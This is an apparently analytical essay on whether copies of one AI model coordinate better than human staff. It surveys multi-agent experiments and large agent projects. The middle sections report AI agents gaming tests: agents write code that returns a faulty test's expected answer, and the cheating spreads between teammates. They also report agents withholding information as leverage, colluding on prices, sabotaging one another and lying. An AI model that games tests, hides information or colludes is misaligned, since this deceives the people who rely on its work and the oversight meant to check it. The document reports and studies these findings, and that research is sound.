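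If a firm's employees were all perfectly loyal, most of Williamson's objections to selective intervention would disappear, since nobody would abuse the machines, manipulate the accounts or trade favours. The firm could organise a million workers as thousands of small businesses and do at least as well as those businesses would on their own. But loyalty wouldn't help a director read a thousand reports or know what a shipper in a distant port had just noticed. If the million workers had to combine their efforts on one large project, these limits could still keep output from rising in proportion to their number.

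## Which coordination costs disappear when workers share the same weights?

Copies of one AI model look rather like the perfectly loyal staff who would answer most of Williamson's objections to large firms. They have no wages to bargain over and no careers to protect, and they all had the same training. Shared weights give copies the same skills and behavioural tendencies, but not the same context. The table lists the costs that slow human organisations and the effect of shared weights on each.

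| Cost | Effect of shared weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and training | Mostly removed | A new copy has every skill the others have, though someone still has to brief it on the project. |
| Staff turnover | Mostly removed | Copies don't resign, and the owner can save their contexts. |
| Shared vocabulary | Mostly removed | Copies understand words and conventions in the same way. |
| Conflicting interests | Reduced | Copies have no private income, but different instructions can set them against each other. |
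| Trust | Reduced | Testing one copy tells the owner a lot about the rest, but behaviour also depends on context. |
| Loss through layers | Reduced | A copy can forward text exactly and will probably read it as the sender meant it. Summaries still leave things out. |
| Limited attention | Remains | Each copy can take in only so much, whoever wrote it. |
| Dispersed local knowledge | Remains | A fact stays in one copy's context until that copy sends it on. |
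| Consistency of shared files | Remains | Two copies can change the same file at once, and similar habits may make this more likely. |
| Waiting | Remains | Identical copies still wait for tests, approvals and one another. |

### The case for very large savings

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered emulations, software that reproduces how a particular human brain works. Shulman argued that copies of one emulation could form a *superorganism*, a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The emulation's owner could save its state when it is most alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman guessed that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The owner could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies and make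 the next generation from the copy that learned best.

The owner would ensure loyalty in the same way, by testing one saved version exhaustively, making as many copies as needed, and replacing each copy before its experiences changed its values. A talk by Shulman (2010), *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, applied the argument to intelligent software in general. Companies already run many AI copies in much this way, using each copy for a single task.

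*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy of brain emulations. The copies of one person form a clan and trust each other more than people trust their families. Firms train one worker and copy it, so training costs little per worker, and they also copy whole teams. Hanson expects these firms to be larger and better managed than ours, with more specialised jobs. Copies that last no longer than a working day do most of the work. This cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the firm gives up whatever they would have learned from the job. Hanson also expects some new costs, because clan members favour one another and coalitions of clans lobby inside firms.

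Dwarkesh expects even larger savings. He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, which could review every code change and handle every negotiation. Every employee would work only for the company's profit. A central AI would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned, and the copies would exchange internal representations instead of words. But he thinks the conflict between shareholders and those who run the firm would get worse, because the AIs in charge would know everything about the firm while shareholders would know no more than they do now.

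In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects to Shulman's argument that workers can share exactly the same values and still coordinate badly. Ten drivers who all want to minimise everyone's delay can still block the same narrow street. Hanson adds that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains that Shulman attributes to shared values. Copies that adapt to different jobs may also develop different values, and finding and correcting those differences could be expensive.

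Trammell takes an intermediate view. New AI researchers can start with identical weights and contexts, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. But that number is still finite, and raising it further takes more research.

Gunther's formula shows how a team's speed-up can jump and still have a ceiling. In the earlier example, with 3% of the work serial, the best team had 44 workers and a speed-up of 13.6. If shared weights cut the cost of keeping up with each colleague to a hundredth, the best team would grow to about 440 workers, but its speed-up would be only about 29. Further savings of this kind could not raise the speed-up past 33, because the serial work would remain. The hundredfold cut is an invented figure, but Trammell's view still seems the most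 plausible of the four, because shared weights mostly remove the costs of adding a worker, while several of the remaining costs grow with the number of colleagues each worker has.

### Training, turnover and vocabulary

In Brooks's example of a late project, one of the three original workers spent a month training two newcomers. If the newcomers had been copies of a worker who already knew the project, all five could have started at once and finished the remaining nine man-months of work in 1.8 months. That would have met the two-month deadline, leaving one man-month for redividing the work and extra testing.

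This works only if the manager copies the context as well as the weights. The new worker then inherits any wrong assumptions the old one made.

Turnover also changes. Trammell points out that AI researchers, unlike human ones, will presumably not leave to start a competitor, and some economic models suggest that this would greatly speed up technological progress. But switching to a newer model replaces a firm's entire staff at once, and a copy's experience disappears with its context unless someone saves it. A firm that relies on short-lived copies of the same model therefore keeps their general skills but may keep losing what they learn about its work.

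Shared vocabulary is the easiest saving to see in practice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that came online together to build a game. Eighteen of them gave their branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name. People would have needed a meeting to agree on a name so quickly, but these agents needed different names, so thinking alike caused a clash.

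### Do copies want the same thing?

A copy gets no share of a firm's income and gains no free time by working less, so it lacks the incentive to free ride that Holmstrom's lawyers have. But a copy's goal comes partly from its instructions, so copies with the same weights can still have different goals if their instructions differ.

Sharing weights did not prevent conflict in an extreme case that Anthropic tested. Three copies of the same model had to translate the same program, but each had instructions to use a different programming language and didn't know about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended with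 one copy shutting the others out or with no settlement. Better models may therefore resolve such conflicts.

Agents with the same instructions can also fail to help each other. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, ran teams of ten agents that all used the same model. The agents started with different subsets of 100 pieces of information, and each always had two tasks that required four pieces. A public directory listed who held what. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept its copy. Every agent had instructions to cooperate and maximise the team's total revenue, but each task's revenue went to the agent that submitted it.

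The best strategy was to ask for everything needed, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it was ready. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The table compares the program's results with those of the AI teams and adds results for teams of twenty.

| Team | Tasks with 10 agents | Tasks with 20 agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 204 | 400 | +96% |
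| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 293 | +82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | +54% |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | +82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | −3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75 | 121 | +61% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | 108 | +74% |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | +113% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 27 | +129% |

For six of the eight models, doubling the team raised output by less than the program's 96%. The two exceptions started from very low levels, and the results for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini varied a lot between runs. When efficiency is measured as tasks completed divided by 400, roughly the maximum, Gemini-2.5-Pro declined modestly, from about 80% in the smaller team to 73.2% in the larger one. Yadav and colleagues report a collapse in efficiency in the larger teams, with Gemini-2.5-Pro falling from 99.8% to 73.2%, but this comparison appears to mix two measures. The 99.8% is the share of ready tasks that the agents submitted.

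Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out whether agents were unable or unwilling to cooperate. When a program answered every request, o3's agents reached 95% of the maximum, so they knew how to ask for information and submit tasks. When a program made the requests and the agents only answered them, they reached 15%. In about 39% of its private notes, o3 discussed withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece "a great bargaining chip". Paying the sender a tenth of a task's value for each piece almost tripled o3's output. The same bonus made little difference to Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, whose notes contained no such reasoning.

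Yadav and colleagues also say that o3-mini withheld information, but the evidence for this is weaker. When its agents made the requests themselves, they answered about 95% of them, and almost none of their notes mentioned withholding. Their output fell from 50% of the maximum to 17% when a program made the requests, so the number of automatic requests may simply have overwhelmed them.

These results show that identical weights and a shared instruction aren't enough to ensure cooperation. They don't show that copies in general refuse to help each other, since the models date from 2025 and the best of them cooperated fairly well. What a copy believes about its partners can also matter. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) found that telling models they were playing against themselves significantly changed how much they cooperated in a game about contributing to a common fund.

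Copies may also cooperate when their owner wants them to compete. Anthropic told three to eight agents to maximise their own profits as rival sellers. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and they matched each other's prices even without one. A firm might want its AI departments to bid against each other so that prices show where resources are worth most, but it can't assume they will compete honestly.

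### Can one copy trust another?

Shulman suggested that if every copy behaves alike, an owner can test one and trust them all. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that reveal a weakness in this plan. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited cheating, such as writing code that just returned the answer the faulty test expected. Agents could report the problem instead.

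Working alone, agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code that labelled each program as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Although the weights were the same throughout, testing one agent alone would have badly misled the owner about the team.

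Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours and the programs were unlabelled. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12% after three rounds.

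Checking the work did not prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated. Vaid suggests accepting a program only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before it is accepted. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid hasn't tested this.

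The experiments probably overstate how much agents cheat in ordinary work, because cheating was the only way to pass every test. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Behavior also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test each time. A firm that picks such a model may need fewer checks, but it can only find that out by testing the model among other agents that break the rules.

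One result supports Shulman's idea of replacing copies regularly. When agents continued in the same conversation, those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Clearing the context removed most of the increase in cheating, but it also removes anything useful the agent didn't write down.

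A trustworthy copy can also unknowingly pass on false information. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As that scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed at about 85%.

### What one copy knows and the others don't

Shared weights should reduce the loss of information between layers of management. If the loss at each of six steps fell from 10% to 1%, about 94% of the director's intention would reach the workers instead of 53%. Copies can also forward a message word for word, which avoids the kind of errors seen in Bartlett's chains of drawings.

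A manager can't forward everything to every copy, because each copy has to read what it receives. Suppose each of a thousand copies writes a 500-token note every day. If every copy reads all the notes, each reads 500,000 tokens a day, and together they read 500 million. With two thousand copies the total is 2 billion, so doubling the number of copies quadruples the reading. Exchanging internal representations might pack more into each message, but the receiver would still have to process it.

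Dwarkesh argues that only the number of chips would limit how much an AI chief executive could oversee. That is true of the executive's copies as a group, which could read every report in the company. But no single copy would know what all the reports said. The copies would have to combine what they had read, as the managers in Radner's model combine their totals.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the people on the spot. AI systems can record know-how that used to exist only in people's heads and analyse much more information centrally. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which ice cream a customer liked, but Walmart's head office can now learn this from its sales data.

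Their model compares central ownership of two businesses, such as cafés, with ownership by the local managers. Let λ be the factor by which running both cafés jointly multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and let α be the share of that value the manager could realise alone. If head office can obtain the knowledge it needs, central ownership is better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

For example, if managers could realise a fifth of the value alone, the gain from joint control has to exceed 60% for it to beat local ownership. If the managers' local knowledge can't be recorded and sent to others, local ownership is always better in the model. AI moves firms from the second situation to the first, so Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms and less independence for local managers. But this gain comes from recording and sending information, so it doesn't depend on whether the workers have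 the same weights.

An agent also has to realise that a fact is worth sending. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave groups of agents decisions in which the facts they all knew pointed to a wrong answer. In one, four agents choose between three places. They all know that a bridge leads to a town with well-supplied hotels. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together rule out the bridge.

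Across 65 such decisions and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The agents could use a fact once they heard it, but they didn't ask what the others knew and settled too early on what they had in common. Larger groups did worse, while simple discussion rules helped substantially. Human groups made the same mistake on three of the tasks, scoring 39% after discussion, while people who had all the facts scored 60%.

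Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents chose between two options. Mythos 5 groups were right about 85% of the time and the other models' groups between 17% and 36%, while single agents with all the facts came close to 100%. The other models' groups did worse than chance because the facts they shared pointed to the wrong option.

Shared files cause trouble for the same reason. Each copy sees only its own latest changes until it checks for others. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building games. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a lot of work on shared files. Every team consisted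 of identical copies, so the improvement came from better models rather than from shared weights.

Waiting can even get worse when workers think alike. When Anthropic gave agents a job queue with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate, they all decided to check it up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted.

### One flaw in every copy

Suppose any given accountant has a 1% chance of misreading a new tax rule. A firm with a hundred accountants who work independently should expect one of them to misread it, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million. If the firm instead uses a hundred copies of an AI with the same 1% chance, and they all read the rule alike, it should still expect one misreading on average. But there is a 99% chance that no copy misreads the rule and a 1% chance that all hundred do.

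The firm could survive one bad tax return far more easily than a hundred. Its usual check by a colleague would also fail, because the colleague would misread the rule too. In practice, copies don't always agree, so the real risk lies somewhere between one bad return and a hundred, but correlated errors still make both extra votes and extra checks less useful.

Once somebody finds a flaw, the firm can also correct every copy with one change to the instructions or the weights, whereas it would have to retrain human accountants one by one. Copies are therefore better suited to work where mistakes show up quickly and the firm can undo them. If a mistake could stay hidden for years, the firm has good reason to pay for a check by a different model or a human.

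### Can copies merge what they learn?

Dwarkesh's picture depends on a central AI absorbing what its copies learn. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can learn after its original training. It can store notes and other records that go into its context later, or its developer can update its weights.

Notes are simpler because any copy can read them immediately, but they take up attention and can mislead. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (2026) found that agents with stored experience repeated less exploration but sometimes skipped checks that the current task needed.

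Updating the weights would give every copy the lesson without filling its context. But researchers have known since 1989 that training a network on one thing after another can overwrite what it learned earlier. If many copies are trained separately, simply averaging their weights preserves the changes they all make but dilutes what only one of them learned, which is usually the part worth passing on. For example, if only one of a thousand copies changes a weight, averaging leaves a thousandth of that change.

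Experiments with image-recognition models fit this account. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) found that merging mostly preserved or improved shared knowledge, while knowledge specific to one task faded quickly. Merging models trained in parallel, as a large team of copies would need to do, worked less well than merging successive versions of one model. Language models may behave differently, and there are more sophisticated merging methods than averaging.

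*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that training an agent to use one computer program also improved its work in others. Agents trained in different programs had 35–45% of their heavily changed weights in common, which suggests that they were learning some of the same skills. But this overlap doesn't show that what they learned would merge well, because two agents can change the same weight in opposite directions.

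A developer can avoid merging weights by collecting the copies' records and training one new model on all of them. This takes time and computing power, and the developer then has to test the new model before using it for every copy. Another difficulty, which Hanson raises in his reply to Shulman, is that a worker trained to be good at every job on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Until developers solve these problems, a copy that discovers something useful will usually have to write it down, and each other copy that needs it will have to use part of its context to read the note.

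## What do controlled experiments on agent teams show?

Several research groups have measured these costs by giving the same job to teams of different sizes. In most of the tests, every agent runs the same model, so the teams already have whatever savings shared weights bring. The results are hard to compare because some tests measure completion time while others measure accuracy or token use, and the team size that is best on one measure can do poorly on another.

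### Twenty small programming tasks

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, had teams of one to five agents write software libraries of twenty Python functions each. Every agent in a team used the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each task came in three versions, which differed in how many functions the agents had to write in order. The last column gives the speed-up that Amdahl's law predicts for five agents.

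| Version | Tasks in a chain | Independent tasks | Amdahl's speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 1.2 |

In the first experiment, a program divided the tasks in advance and gave the whole chain to one agent. The speed-ups followed the order the law predicts. Highly parallel jobs had a median speed-up of 2.19, below the law's prediction, and highly serial jobs barely sped up. Only the Claude teams came close to the law's prediction on the parallel jobs.

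A team can exceed the speed-up given by Amdahl's law, which Mieczkowski and colleagues treat as an upper limit, if other agents keep working while one works through the chain. In the mixed version, one agent could write the ten functions in the chain while a second wrote the other ten. If all the functions took equally long, the speed-up would be 2, whereas Amdahl's formula gives 1.33 for two agents. The teams may therefore have fallen further short of what was possible than the comparison with Amdahl's law suggests.

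In the second experiment, the agents chose their own tasks. The median speed-up across all jobs was 0.88, compared with 1.36 when the program assigned the tasks, so the typical self-organised team was slower than a single agent. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents edited the same file at once, replaced functions that a teammate had finished, and started tasks before the ones they depended on. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the first task and disagreed on how many decimal places it needed.

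Agents with nothing to do also kept sending messages. In one run, 45% of replies achieved nothing, and some only congratulated a teammate on finishing a task. Larger self-organised teams used more tokens but were no faster. Even with tasks assigned in advance, teams on serial jobs used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent for an average speed-up of only 1.13 times.

Letting agents choose their own tasks had one advantage, because a fast agent could take over work that a slow one hadn't started. The slowest agent trailed the average by a median of 1.4 seconds a round in self-organised teams and 2.6 seconds in the others.

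Some features of the design make teams look better than they would be in practice. The program that assigned the tasks already knew which depended on which, so planning took no time. Self-organised teams also ran out of time so often that the researchers needed 91 retries, and the results leave out the runs that failed. However, the tasks were tiny, which makes teams look worse. One of the functions adds two numbers, and agents can easily spend longer discussing who should write it than writing it. Agents with an hour's work each would spend a much smaller share of their time on the same few messages.

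### Dividing a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of ways to organise a team. Nature Machine Intelligence published it in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The latest version covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

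Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team, most of which had three working agents. In *independent* teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. *Centralised* teams had an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job, assigns the parts and combines the results. In *decentralised* teams, the agents debated as equals, and *hybrid* teams had both an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

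| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

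The financial questions divide naturally among agents. One agent could study regulation and news about a company while another read its official filings and a third looked at its operations. In PlanCraft, an agent has to make an object from the materials it holds, often by looking up a recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check materials that everyone could already see, and a third carry out the only necessary step.

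Each team had about the same total token budget as the single agent. A centralised team took 27.7 turns on average and a single agent 7.2, so the team had about a quarter as many tokens per turn. The experiment therefore tests whether dividing a fixed budget among several agents helps, whereas an owner who adds copies usually adds tokens too. The gain in financial analysis is more impressive because the team did much better without extra tokens, but the losses in planning might be smaller if each agent had a full budget. The budgets were also small, at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

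Only one part of the study varied the number of agents, testing teams of up to nine with two Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. Decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

### Do better models need teams less?

According to Kim and colleagues, extra agents are unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This rule was right for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%) in SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. However, they fitted the final formula to data that included both benchmarks, so this isn't a fully independent test. The office tasks are an exception, since a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time and the best kind of team still did slightly better.

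Gains get smaller because an agent that already succeeds 80% of the time can raise its success rate by at most a quarter, to 100%. This limit doesn't explain why some teams do worse than a single agent.

The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. After Kim and colleagues correct for this, success rates are still clearly higher where a single agent does well, as one would expect. But the term in their formula that makes extra agents less useful at high success rates has a p-value of 0.105, which researchers would not normally count as significant.

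The claims became more modest between versions. In January 2026, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu) described 180 combinations on four benchmarks and a formula that accounted for about 51% of the variation in scores. With the two extra benchmarks, the figure is 37%. The abstract of the published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

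The formula still picks the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it. But when the researchers applied it to three newer models doing web research, it wrongly predicted each time that hybrid teams would do best. The newer models' results do fit the threshold. GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and 48% in its best kind of team, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%.

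The threshold concerns how hard a task is for a particular model, so better models won't necessarily have less use for teams. Someone whose agent now succeeds at 90% of last year's tasks will probably give it harder ones, and its success rate may then fall below 45% again.

### Why tokens per agent is a poor guide

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested teams of 1 to 32 agents on eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. All the agents ran on a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. Total token use rose throughout.

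Suppose a job takes 64,000 tokens of work however many agents share it, and each pair of agents uses another 2,000 tokens to coordinate. Tokens per agent are lowest with eight agents, but that doesn't make eight the best team size, because every added agent raises the total number of tokens the job takes.

| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| 4 | 76,000 | 19,000 |
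| 8 | 120,000 | 15,000 |
| 16 | 304,000 | 19,000 |
| 32 | 1,056,000 | 33,000 |

A single agent produces the cheapest result, even though tokens per agent are lowest with eight. The average falls at first only because more agents share the same work.

Wu and colleagues show that coordination eventually uses up tokens faster than sharing the work saves them for each agent. They acknowledge that their measure doesn't directly capture finishing time or quality. It could indicate speed if all the agents worked at the same time, did equal shares and never waited for each other, but that is unlikely in these teams, which also had a product manager, an architect and a project manager. It doesn't indicate quality because agents that leave out half the features of an online shop also use few tokens.

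They also tried an arrangement based on Brooks's surgical team, with specialists who communicate mainly through a coordinator. Across five applications, it completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an existing system that assigns agents to roles. But it used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long, so better organisation may not fully explain the improvement. In a comparison with Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, it completed 86% of the functions and Claude Code completed 82%. The two used about the same number of tokens, but the team took a third longer.

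### Discussing one question

The studies above gave agents work they could divide. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) instead had one to eight agents discuss a single question. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and then the first agent gave the answer. No steps run in parallel, so the process takes four steps with one agent and 25 with eight. A larger team therefore always takes longer, and accuracy is the only thing it can improve.

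With small models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell as the number of agents grew. With models about ten times that size, it often rose at first and then fell. Li and colleagues argue that a few agents can correct one another's mistakes, but that more agents bring repetition and conflicting lines of reasoning. Accuracy fell most in mathematics and logic, because one wrong step can ruin the answer. On abstract algebra, Llama-3.1-70B was 27 percentage points less accurate with eight agents than with one.

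Larger teams also produce longer conversations, and models can get worse at using long texts. To separate the effect of length from that of team size, Li and colleagues added meaningless filler so that every team's conversation had the same length. Qwen2.5-72B still did best on abstract algebra with four agents, getting 73% correct, compared with 61% for two and 65% for eight. This makes length alone an unlikely explanation. But filler is easier to ignore than seven other agents' arguments, so the test doesn't show whether the agents failed to coordinate or had too much relevant text to weigh.

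The samples were also very small. The teams answered 17 questions per subject three times each, for 51 answers. The scores for Qwen2.5-72B therefore represent 31, 37 and 33 correct answers, and a drop of four could easily be luck. Llama's drop of 14 is harder to dismiss as luck. Accuracy also didn't always rise and then fall. In philosophy, Llama's accuracy fell and then partly recovered, and when Li and colleagues used a different system for running the debate, it fell steadily from two agents to eight.

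In other tests, bigger discussions also brought little benefit, though they did not always lower performance. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared groups of three and five agents on a logic puzzle. Agents that began with a wrong answer corrected themselves slightly more often in the larger groups, but the final scores were almost the same, at 0.789 and 0.798 out of 1. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), teams worked through a series of tasks and kept a memory of earlier ones. Larger teams generally did better, but with one model three agents beat five, and with another five overtook seven after about the fifth task.

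### Do the limits hold for larger teams?

In each of the four main studies, adding agents stopped helping on at least some jobs or measures by the time a team had about eight. None of the teams had more than 32 agents, and most had fewer than ten. The jobs were short, developers have since released much better models, and none of the studies trained its agents to work together. The results could therefore reflect a general limit on teams or the weaknesses of these particular agents.

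Adding agents doesn't always make results worse. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) tested teams of up to 256 agents using the small model GPT-4.1-mini. Going from 8 agents to 64 raised token use by only 12%, and quality stayed the same, but the larger teams didn't finish any sooner. Quality was already 0.95 out of 1 with eight agents, which left almost no room for improvement. With 256 agents, about 45% chose to do nothing. That was a sensible way to avoid harm, but it meant the extra agents contributed nothing to these tasks.

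A harder job gives a team of agents more to do. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested teams on rebuilding large programs from scratch in six hours, without internet access. The five programs were the hardest in a benchmark of 200 and included the video tool FFmpeg. Every agent ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and chose its own work, without an orchestrator. The score is the share of tests that the rebuilt program passes, averaged over the five programs.

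| Agents | Tests passed | Gain per agent added (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | – |
| 8 | 20.7% | 0.20 |
| 32 | 26.5% | 0.24 |
| 128 | 28.8% | 0.02 |

The score was still rising at 128 agents, but each agent added after the first 32 contributed about a tenth as much as those added before. Zhan and colleagues tried 1,024 agents on one program, the document converter pandoc. One agent passed 33.9% of pandoc's tests, 128 passed 50.9% and 1,024 passed 55.1%, so the last 896 agents added about four percentage points.

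Larger teams also reached a given score sooner. When rebuilding pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, 32 agents by the one-hour check and 8 agents by the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast. The speedup was far from proportional, but it contradicts any general rule that teams stop gaining at about eight agents. Mieczkowski and colleagues, by contrast, found that self-organised teams were slower than one agent. Rebuilding pandoc offers far more separate work than their twenty short functions, and the pandoc experiment used a newer model, so we can't tell which difference mattered more.

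All of these teams had six hours, so the largest could use far more tokens than a single agent. The scores alone can't show how much of the gain came from cooperation, because the best of 1,024 separate attempts would probably also beat a single attempt.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares cooperating agents with agents working separately. The cooperating agents post short messages about finished work to a shared store and search it when they need something. Each search returns a limited number of messages, so an agent doesn't have to read more per search as the team grows. The results are ranked partly by how often other messages cite them.

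The table shows how the small model Qwen3.5-9B performed with this system.

| Task | 1 agent | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 38.1% | 65.3% |
| Formal mathematical proofs (FATE-M) | 24.0% | 56.0% |
| Finding contradictions in software manuals | 4.1% | 29.4% |

On a fourth benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the gains stopped at eight agents. Separate agents also improved as their number grew, but they scored lower than cooperating agents at every team size on all four benchmarks. Their token use roughly doubled each time their number doubled, because they repeated one another's searches. In web research and the search for contradictions, the cooperating agents' total token use grew more slowly than their number. On SWE-bench Verified, four cooperating agents scored 80%, the same as eight separate agents, with about half the tokens.

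Not all of the advantage came from cooperation, because even a single agent did better when it had the store to itself. The contradiction test also favours large teams, since it scores them on how many of twenty planted contradictions they find, with no penalty for false reports. Web research tasks provide better evidence because each question has a definite answer.

Qi and colleagues also tested teams in which every agent had to read everything the others produced, as in Li's teams. On web research and the contradiction test, adding agents to these teams helped little and sometimes hurt. With about 20 million tokens per web-research question, eight agents using the searchable store answered 60% correctly, while sixteen agents sharing a single running record answered 26% correctly. Both teams used the same model, so at least some of the low limits in the earlier experiments probably came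 from how much each agent had to read.

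## What have the largest agent teams produced, and how were they organised?

In 2026, developers ran some agent teams on jobs that took days instead of minutes, and some of the teams were much larger than those in most experiments. The accounts of the four projects below come from the companies that ran them. Companies tend to publish their successes, so these accounts are better evidence of what a large team can do than of how often it succeeds.

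| Project | Agents at once | Time | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (Anthropic) | 16 | Two weeks | Equal agents choosing their own tasks |
| Web browser (Cursor) | Hundreds | About a week | Planners giving tasks to workers |
| Navier–Stokes proof (OpenAI) | About 10,000 | 88 hours | Separate groups, with people moving agents and ideas between them |
| Enzyme search (Anthropic) | About 950 | 21 hours | Parallel search with high-level direction from scientists |

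### Sixteen agents write a compiler

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the language C from scratch. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions that a processor can run. The copies produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, and their compiler could build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

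No agent was in charge. A simple program ran each agent in a loop, so an agent that finished one task started another in a fresh session. An agent claimed a task by putting a small text file named after the task, called a *lock file*, in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the software that stored the shared code, rejected the second claim, and the second agent had to pick another task. After finishing, the agent merged its changes with everyone else's and deleted its lock file. Otherwise the agents communicated only through the code and notes they left in the project.

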